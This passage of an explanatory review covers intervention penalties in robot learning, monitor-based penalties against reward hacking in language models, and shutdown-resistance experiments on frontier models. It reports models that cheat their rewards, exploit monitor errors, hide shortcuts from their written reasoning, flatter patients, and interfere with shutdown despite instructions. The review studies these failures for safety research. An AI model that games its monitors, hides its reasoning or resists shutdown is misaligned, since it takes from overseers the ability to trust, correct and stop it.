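Pronovost and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stopped it if it descended too quickly near the ground. The lander trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, while the one anchored to a prior policy learned to land.

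In other tests, the supervisor compared each action with the best available one and stopped the lander if the action's expected score fell short by more than a threshold, B. They used thresholds of 1, 3 and 5, on a task where a successful landing scores at least 200. RLIF worked well with strict supervision and got worse as the threshold rose, while RIFT improved on its prior policy throughout. They also made the supervisor slow or unreliable, with these rates of successful landing:

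| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Stops the lander 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops the lander 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 60% of good flights | 56% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 98% of good flights | 43% | 78% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

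Most of the RLIF figures have margins of error of about 15 to 25 points, so small differences in that column mean little, but the collapse under delay is clear. A late stop penalises a step that had nothing to do with the fault. False stops do more damage to RIFT than missed stops because missed stops only make the average penalty smaller, whereas false stops also prevent the learner from seeing the rest of the flight.

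How much the anchor helps depends on the prior policy. In one test, the prior was trained only on the intervention signal and landed nearly half the time. RIFT barely changed it, because the prior contained no information about the task beyond what the interventions already provided. With a useful prior, RIFT could learn behaviour it had not been shown. When the supervisor stopped even descents that an expert would make, the lander learned to approach more slowly than the expert did and to circle back if its first attempt failed.

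All of these supervisors were simulated, either by an optimal policy or by a fixed rule. Pronovost and colleagues chose simulation because it let them control exactly when interventions happened, and they left tests with human supervisors for later work.

The lander that stayed aloft had learned to avoid states in which its supervisor would want to stop it. It hadn't resisted the supervisor, who could still stop it at any time. Likewise, none of the studies that trained real robots with takeover penalties reports a robot interfering with the person supervising it. But these robots had little opportunity to interfere, because their actions were movements of an arm or hand, the person held the controls, and separate software recorded each takeover. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a robot would do if it could block someone's view or talk them out of stepping in.

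### When ending the episode acts as a penalty

Interruptions can discourage a learner even without a penalty, as the off-switch gridworld showed. Pronovost and colleagues found the same effect when they set the intervention reward in RIFT to zero. The lander should have kept its prior policy, but because the software treated each emergency stop as the end of the episode, the lander learned to avoid stops and its rate of successful landing collapsed.

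The cause is a term in the learning target. If a stop is the true end of the episode, the target for the step before it is

−e,

where e is 1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise, multiplied by whatever penalty the designers have chosen. If the episode merely breaks off there, the target is

−e + γ × V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of carrying on from the next state. Suppose the warehouse robot still expects to earn 10 points when someone stops it. With no penalty and hardly any discounting, the step before the stop is worth about 10 under the second target and nothing under the first. The robot has in effect lost 10 points for being stopped. RIFT uses the second target for this reason, although the stop still ends the flight.

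If every step loses points, the hidden term can instead reward a stop, much as the language models in the island gridworld benefited from falling into the water.

### When people actually step in

The simulated supervisors mostly judge one action at a time, whereas people seem to respond to the robot's recent progress. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. Compared with the best available action, the robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. Its recent progress was different, having stalled or reversed before people stepped in.

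A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of takeovers in data it hadn't seen, against 45% for a model based on single bad actions. It was still a poor predictor, since only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers, compared with 11% for the single-action model and 8% for random guessing.

This makes the stranded lander seem somewhat less likely in practice, because a person would probably take over from a machine that hovered without landing. In the geometric picture, such a supervisor removes hovering from the minimal-intervention face. But the supervisor also gives the robot an incentive to keep showing signs of progress whether or not it is getting the task done. The −1 also becomes less accurate, because it falls on the last step of a stall that may have begun many steps earlier, much as it did with the slow supervisor.

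In another test, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either task within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. This suggests that RLIF is less dependable with real supervisors than the early results implied, though it doesn't contradict the method's success with the peg and the cloth, since the tasks and the training differed.

People's corrections were also poor. After a typical human correction, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, and 30% of takeovers left it further from its goal. Designers who want robots to learn from takeovers therefore can't rely on the corrections alone, and have found several ways to limit the timing signal's effect on the robot's incentives.

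### Making the penalty small, or making it match failure

The simplest way to stop a robot from doing nothing is to reward it for completing the task. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives 10 points for success, subtracts 0.05 for each step without success, and leaves takeovers out of the reward. A robot that hovers therefore keeps losing points, and it has no direct incentive to avoid or seek takeovers.

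*Res-HIL* adds a small, fading takeover penalty to the robot's task reward. The robot loses 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05 points on the last three steps before each of the first two takeovers in an episode, or about 0.1 points per takeover. It earns 10 points for success and loses 2 for failure. Ignoring discounting, it would therefore avoid one of these takeovers only if doing so lowered its chance of success by less than about 0.8 percentage points. It gains nothing by avoiding later takeovers.

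Delay doesn't benefit the robot either if it holds up the task. The discount factor is 0.97, so finishing one step later lowers the value of an imminent success by 0.3 points, three times the penalty for a takeover. The robot also has little reason to invite help. The learning rule, like Q-learning, bases the value of each step on what the robot itself would do next, so a rescue by the operator doesn't in itself raise the value of the preceding mistake.

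Even this small penalty helped on an easy peg-insertion task. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92% after 30 minutes, and people still had to keep intervening. Copying the operator's corrections mattered more, since the robot reached only 20% without it.

*ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, deducts 500 points for a takeover. A failure without a takeover also loses 500 points, so the robot can't avoid the penalty by failing before the operator steps in. Every ordinary step loses 1 point and there is no discounting, so delaying a takeover doesn't reduce its penalty. The penalty comes after the operator has settled into the controls and begun to make real progress. Operators of humanoid robots often hesitate or pull the hand back at first, and if the penalty came at the start of the takeover, those movements would look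 like part of a good recovery.

Over three rounds of training, the humanoid's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. Those gains come from the whole method, including its use of videos of people doing the tasks, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

### Keeping takeovers out of the reward

A takeover also reflects the operator's habits and attention, and a robot that loses reward for it may learn to avoid perfectly safe situations. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, respond by removing the signal from the reward. In their system, WHIRL, a network learns from past takeovers to predict the probability that the operator will take over at the next step. This prediction influences the actor, the part of the system that chooses actions, but not the critic, the part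 that estimates long-term reward. The actor's training includes the score

predicted reward − 1.0 × chance of the episode ending − 0.4 × chance of a takeover − 1.0 × uncertainty.

The robot still has an incentive to avoid takeovers, because the actor improves this score by choosing actions that make a takeover seem less likely. But WHIRL's term covers only the next step, whereas a penalty in the reward passes back through the critic to every earlier step, so it can favour a long detour around places where the operator usually takes over. WHIRL's term gives the robot no reason to invite a takeover, and it favours delaying one only from one moment to the next.

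The design also guards against the drifting recogniser described earlier, because the network learns its predictions from the operator's recorded use of a foot pedal and the actor's training can't alter them. The actor could still steer towards situations where the prediction is wrongly low, as the Road Runner agent did with its supervising network. The uncertainty term partly discourages this by making unfamiliar situations less attractive.

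Yin and colleagues tested WHIRL on a robot hand with five tasks, including picking up blocks and opening a drawer. WHIRL's success rates were 17 to 30 percentage points higher than those of a similar system without the predictive model. On the drawer task, humans controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% for the other system. The model also predicts other things, so they reran two of the tasks with only the takeover term switched off. The robot then took longer to stop needing help, which suggests that the term was useful. But each result comes from a single training run, and the only operator knew which method was running.

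*UniIntervene++* gives more of the supervision to a learned agent, which decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with a human available as a backstop. This saves the operator time, but the agent learns alongside the robot it supervises, so the robot can learn to exploit any gaps in the agent's judgement.

### Rewarding takeovers without inviting them

Teegavarapu and colleagues reward human takeovers instead of penalising them. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the steps in which a human is in control, so that the robot explores the kinds of movement people show it. This risks teaching the robot to get stuck so that someone comes to help.

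The critic would pass some of the bonus back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. Suppose the warehouse robot jams itself in a doorway, and the supervisor takes over and backs it out, which earns a bonus of 0.5. As the robot learns to copy that move, the value the critic assigns to being jammed rises by up to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.97, a rise of 0.5 adds about 0.49 to the value of the step that jammed the robot, about 0.47 to the step before that, and progressively less to earlier steps.

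Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. A task critic learns only from the task reward. An optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic's estimate for the value of everything afterwards. Backing out of the doorway still earns the extra 0.5, but driving into it earns nothing extra, so the bonus encourages the robot to try the human's correction without encouraging it to cause the situation that called for it. The method has no penalty for takeovers, so the robot avoids or delays them only as far as the task reward makes that worthwhile.

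In a small simulation, a robot had to cross a 20-by-20 grid to a goal with help from a simulated expert. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck instead of heading for the goal. With two separate critics, it learned an efficient route. On simulated arm tasks, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

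Q-OIL also reduced the need for help on real robots. When a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in 50% of trials after 17 takeovers. The same system without the bonus needed 36 takeovers and never completed the task. If the bonus had taught the robot to seek help, the number of takeovers should have gone up. However, Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network extends the bonus to steps that resemble those under human control, and some of these may be steps the robot takes on its own just before it gets stuck.

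## What language models do under monitors and shutdown notices

A robot that learns from takeovers has a person at the controls, but no one can read all of the 100,000 answers that a language model can write in a single training run. Developers can instead use a monitor that scores each answer and lowers the model's reward if it detects something unwanted. The model can then avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor misses.

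### Three tasks with flawed rewards

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built three tasks in which a model could earn reward by cheating. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on each task with GRPO, and ran every experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order.

In the coding task, the model earned 3 points for code that passed a set of tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. A flaw in the scoring let it collect all 3.5 points without solving the problem. In the biography task, it earned points for the number of facts, the share that were true, and the quality of the writing, so it could earn more points by inventing facts.

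In the medical task, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. It learned to flatter patients even though a correct answer always earned more. Always agreeing with the patient earns an average of 0.75 points (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), so it is roughly the better policy for a model that would otherwise be right less than three-quarters of the time.

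Without a monitor, the model ended up cheating in all ten coding runs. Wong and colleagues then tried two kinds of monitor. A probe, which is a small network, read the model's internal activity, and a judge, which is a much larger language model, read the finished answer. They set each monitor to mistakenly flag about 5% of honest answers, and subtracted points from any answer it flagged. Most runs still ended in cheating. After training against the judge, the model was only slightly better at solving problems honestly than it had been before any training, and after training against the probe it was slightly worse.

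### When honest attempts pay better

To find out whether the monitors were just too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. A model can't learn to exploit such a monitor, because every style of cheating is equally likely to go undetected.

Against the monitor that was right 90% of the time, they calculated that cheating was worth 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. Both figures follow if a flag subtracts 3 points, as much as a correct solution earns. A cheat gets 3.5 points and the monitor flags it nine times in ten:

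3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt gets 0.5 for compiling, succeeds about 35% of the time, and draws a false flag one time in ten:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

In general, with these rewards, honesty pays better when

r − f > 1 − s,

where r is the share of cheats that the monitor flags, f is the share of honest attempts it flags, and s is the share of problems the model can solve. At a solve rate of 35%, the gap between r and f has to be more than 65 percentage points. The random monitor that was right 90% of the time has a gap of 80 points. One that was right 70% of the time has a gap of only 40, which makes cheating worth 1.4 and honesty 0.65.

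The formula also shows why problem difficulty matters. At the start of training, the model could solve about 20% of the standard problems. At that rate, cheating and honesty both earn 0.8 points even under the 90% monitor. On an easier set, where the model started at 49%, the gap would need to be only 51 points. Easier problems did reduce cheating in the experiments. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on the easy set ended in cheating, and cheating took hold about 70 steps later on average.

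### Monitors whose errors a model can learn

The real monitors did worse than this arithmetic predicts. Even the random 70% monitor, which should have left cheating better rewarded, did at least as well as real monitors that had matched or beaten its accuracy in tests before training. A real monitor, unlike a random one, makes its mistakes on particular kinds of answers, so training can find and reward those answers.

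At a solve rate of 35%, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts must catch more than 70% of cheats for honesty to earn more reward than cheating. A monitor that meets this threshold at first may fall well short later. In three of the runs with a judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other judges not used in those runs also became 30% to 34% less accurate on the model's answers, so checking the results with a second judge would have revealed only part of the problem.

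Wong and colleagues' judge was already held fixed, and its accuracy fell because the answers it evaluated changed. It therefore doesn't help to apply the remedy for drift in a robot, which is to keep the reward from adjusting the recogniser.

Another weakness of a probe is that it reads the same network the reward is changing. Wong and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the probe's scores on the internal activity of the trained model and the original model. With the ordinary probe, scores drifted down by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drift came after cheating was already common, so checking only the finished model would have given the wrong impression of how the monitor first failed.

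The researchers also trained a probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had cheated freely. When they repeated those runs with this probe in place, the model didn't start cheating and the probe's scores didn't drift. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with the data in a new order, but its scores drifted by 0.32, more than the ordinary probe's. A low rate of cheating therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe still works, which matters if developers want to use it again after training.

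More capable judges remained more effective after the model trained against them. All the judges scored about the same before training, but the model solved 19.4% of problems honestly after training against GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving a score helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

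A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and discard any answer the monitor flags. Training then neither penalizes nor reinforces the flagged answer, because the answer isn't used.

With the coding task's rewards, penalizing detected cheats creates a 3-point difference between two cheats that differ only in whether the monitor notices them. Discarding detected cheats instead removes that direct penalty, but every undetected cheat still earns the full 3.5 points, while honest attempts average 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. Discarding therefore leaves fewer examples that reinforce cheating, but the remaining ones still favor it over honesty, much as deleting the interrupted trips made a poor corridor look good.

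The results fit this fairly well. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged answers, the probe's scores stopped drifting, but the model still learned to cheat in some runs where the probe had been wrong from the start. With judges, discarding flagged answers worked no better than penalizing them.

Wong and colleagues also varied how much of the reward came from the monitor. Light penalties didn't stop the cheating, and they were too small for the model to need to get around the monitor. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating, but when the monitor was a probe, they also came with more drift. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving almost only wrong answers. These models kept the penalty low without doing the task, like a robot that parks to avoid a human takeover.

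Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned from the coding task to the other two. They made the monitors more sensitive, used easier problems, and switched to a stronger judge or, with probes, to discarding:

| Task and monitor | Change in cheating compared with no monitor |
|---|---|
| Medical, improved probe | −22.4 points |
| Medical, improved judge | −23.2 points |
| Biography, improved probe | −9 points |
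| Biography, improved judge | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the flaw in its reward, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. The ordinary probe had not helped in either task. Testing a probe before training can overstate how well it will work. The biography probe caught 68% of cases in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of the invented facts that appeared once the model began to cheat.

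The stronger judges did well, but the results come from one small model and from flaws that the experimenters had planted and could label exactly. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut a model will find can't tune a monitor to catch it. Wong and colleagues say that monitoring is no substitute for fixing the reward.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Qwen3-4B answered without written reasoning. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who read it can often see a model deciding to take a shortcut. If a penalty applies to that reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without writing about it.

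Google ran into this by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

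Features of the answers that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have thought it was improving.

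Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about them in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase in shortcuts, because shortcuts can also become more common in training for other reasons, and the quoted passage compares only what the model wrote. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

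Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had already reported this finding in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used a language model to read another model's reasoning and penalise that model for cheating. Wong and colleagues summarise the study as showing that such penalties can fail to stop the cheating and can lead the model to hide it in its reasoning. They also report, citing later work by Drori and colleagues, that the same may happen even if the monitor reads only the final answer. Not penalising the reasoning directly is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough to stop the model from hiding its cheating.

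As in the warehouse robot example, the designers meant to penalize the act but instead penalized recognition of it. Tying the penalty to the act would solve this, but developers use a monitor because they can't observe the act reliably. They can keep one source of evidence out of the reward, so that training doesn't directly reward the model for spoiling it, but they must then leave some detected misbehaviour unpunished.

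### Telling models that they will be shut down

Monitor experiments attach a reward to detection, but nobody in them tries to stop the model. In other experiments, researchers tell an already trained model that it is about to be shut down and give no reward for what it does next.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

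According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message said that this instruction took priority over any other.

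Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Developers can use this prompt to give instructions that a model reads before the user's message and that usually have more authority. Across all the variations, some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

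The rates without an instruction are less alarming than they look, because the models had a task to finish and no one had told them that the shutdown mattered more. Grok 4's 67% with the instruction is harder to excuse, because the instruction put the shutdown ahead of the task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for the cause of the resistance in the same setting. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When the prompt stated clearly that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. According to Thorstad, the team eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance also disappeared when the prompt explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable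 system.

Thorstad draws a cautious conclusion. None of the trials involved serious harm, they all used one kind of task, and most of the resistance that persisted under clear instructions came from a single model. These are good reasons not to treat the results as a forecast of catastrophe, but weaker reasons to dismiss them, since a safeguard that depends on perfectly worded instructions is not very good.

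### Newer models and signed requests

A test built around one list of maths problems may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning any record of an AI agent at work into a shutdown test. It cuts the record off at some point, inserts a request to stop, and tests how a model responds.

They tested seven models on 150 pieces of software work, 50 each from SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems), Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and AI assistants). They tested each model with six kinds of request at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

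Each request carried a digital signature, and the model could ask the software to check it. The model could also stop, postpone or refuse. Biyani and colleagues counted it as failing to comply if it postponed, refused or just carried on working. They also ran a smaller set of tests on the first two collections with no signature and no way of checking who had sent the request. The table gives the percentage of responses that failed to comply:

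| Model | SWE-bench, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, unsigned | SWE-chat, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
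| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

The signed rates are much lower than those from the maths problems, but that doesn't prove that newer models are more willing to stop, because the tests differed. Schlatter and colleagues gave models a shutdown mechanism they could interfere with. Here, a model only had to respond to a request, and the software blocked any commands it tried to run.

Some of the resistance to unsigned requests was probably prudent, since an agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues tested this by hiding false stop requests in files and search results that the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Fable 5's 23% on Terminal-Bench and Gemini's 4% may therefore reflect each model's trust in unsigned text as much as its willingness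 to be shut down. A signature lets a model obey real requests and refuse false ones, as Holtman's encrypted messages were meant to do for a simulated agent.

A few responses are harder to explain in this way, because the model confirmed that the signature was genuine and still didn't stop. These made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, but less than 1% of all responses in each collection. Some may still be mistakes about the procedure, since in 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

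The SWE-chat tests, which were built from real conversations, were also harder to recognise as tests. Two other language models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 79% for SWE-chat, 81% for transcripts of ordinary use, and 95% and 98% for the other two collections. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test should therefore have had less reason to suspect one on SWE-chat, but four of the seven models had no failures there.

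### Why a model might carry on

The models act as if finishing a task were worth something and stopping were worth nothing, which explains much of this behaviour. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of a record to 1.2% near the end, and models said more often that they had nearly finished. Of the six requests, the one stating that the task had been cancelled and that nobody would use the work produced the fewest failures in all three collections. The theory would predict this, because cancelling a task removes the value of finishing it.

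That pattern has exceptions. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked in the middle of the record and fell towards the end. In the unsigned tests, an emergency halt from a human overseer produced the fewest failures, and a warning that the model had nearly used up its computing budget produced the most. Some models took this warning as a reason to hurry, although it ended with an order to stop.

Ambiguous orders clearly contribute to resistance too. GPT-5 and o3 almost stopped resisting once a user told them to allow the shutdown, and Google DeepMind's clearer prompts had the same effect on the models it tested. But if a model usually responds to conflicting instructions by continuing to work, something other than the ambiguity must have made it favor that choice.

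Graded training is a plausible source of this tendency. Developers reward reasoning models for solving many problems whose answers software can check. A model trained this way may keep acting as if someone were about to grade its work. One informal experiment tried to use this habit by rewriting the maths test as a scoring scheme. The prompt offered points for finishing the task unless a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for the shutdown. This is a plain-English version of a two-branch utility function like the one from Soares and colleagues. With this prompt, telling the models that they would never run again didn't noticeably increase resistance to shutdown.

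The same warning did increase resistance under the original prompts. This is the main evidence for self-preservation, and taken alone it would be fairly worrying. But a model that valued its own survival for its own sake should also have resisted when the scoring scheme rewarded shutdown, or when it was told in Google DeepMind's prompt that it would be wiped and replaced. The warning is also an unusual thing to tell a model, and may have prompted some models to imitate the many fictional machines that fight to stay on.

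A motive to finish the task is therefore the better explanation for most of these results. This motive probably comes from graded training, and unclear orders bring it out. It can still cause harm, because a model that keeps going to finish its maths problems has the same motive as the warehouse robot that hides from its supervisor. Unlike with the robot, though, a clear instruction seems to be enough to change most current models' behaviour, which suggests that they give weight to being asked, as Thorstad thinks advanced agents might.

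The models' own explanations are only weak evidence for any of this. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in 52% of their failures. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the request looked suspicious, but most of those responses came from Qwen, and few included the signature check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues used another language model to label the reasons and don't claim the labels reveal the models' real motives.

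None of these shutdown tests actually rewarded models for stopping or continuing; the points in the rewritten maths test existed only in the prompt. Nobody knows what task payoff and stop payoff would describe these models, or whether they have anything that works like a payoff, so the thresholds for preventing and provoking a stop can't be checked against the observed rates. Checking them would require researchers to train otherwise identical models with different rewards for being stopped, as Thornley and colleagues did on a small scale with DReST, and then compare how the models respond to the same notice.

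The tests with signed requests also leave out the behaviour that worried Soares and colleagues most. Each test begins when the request arrives, so an agent that had talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues suggest giving agents some influence over whether and when the request is sent. They also want to test models that have acquired harmful goals in training, because every model in their study was only trying to finish assigned work.
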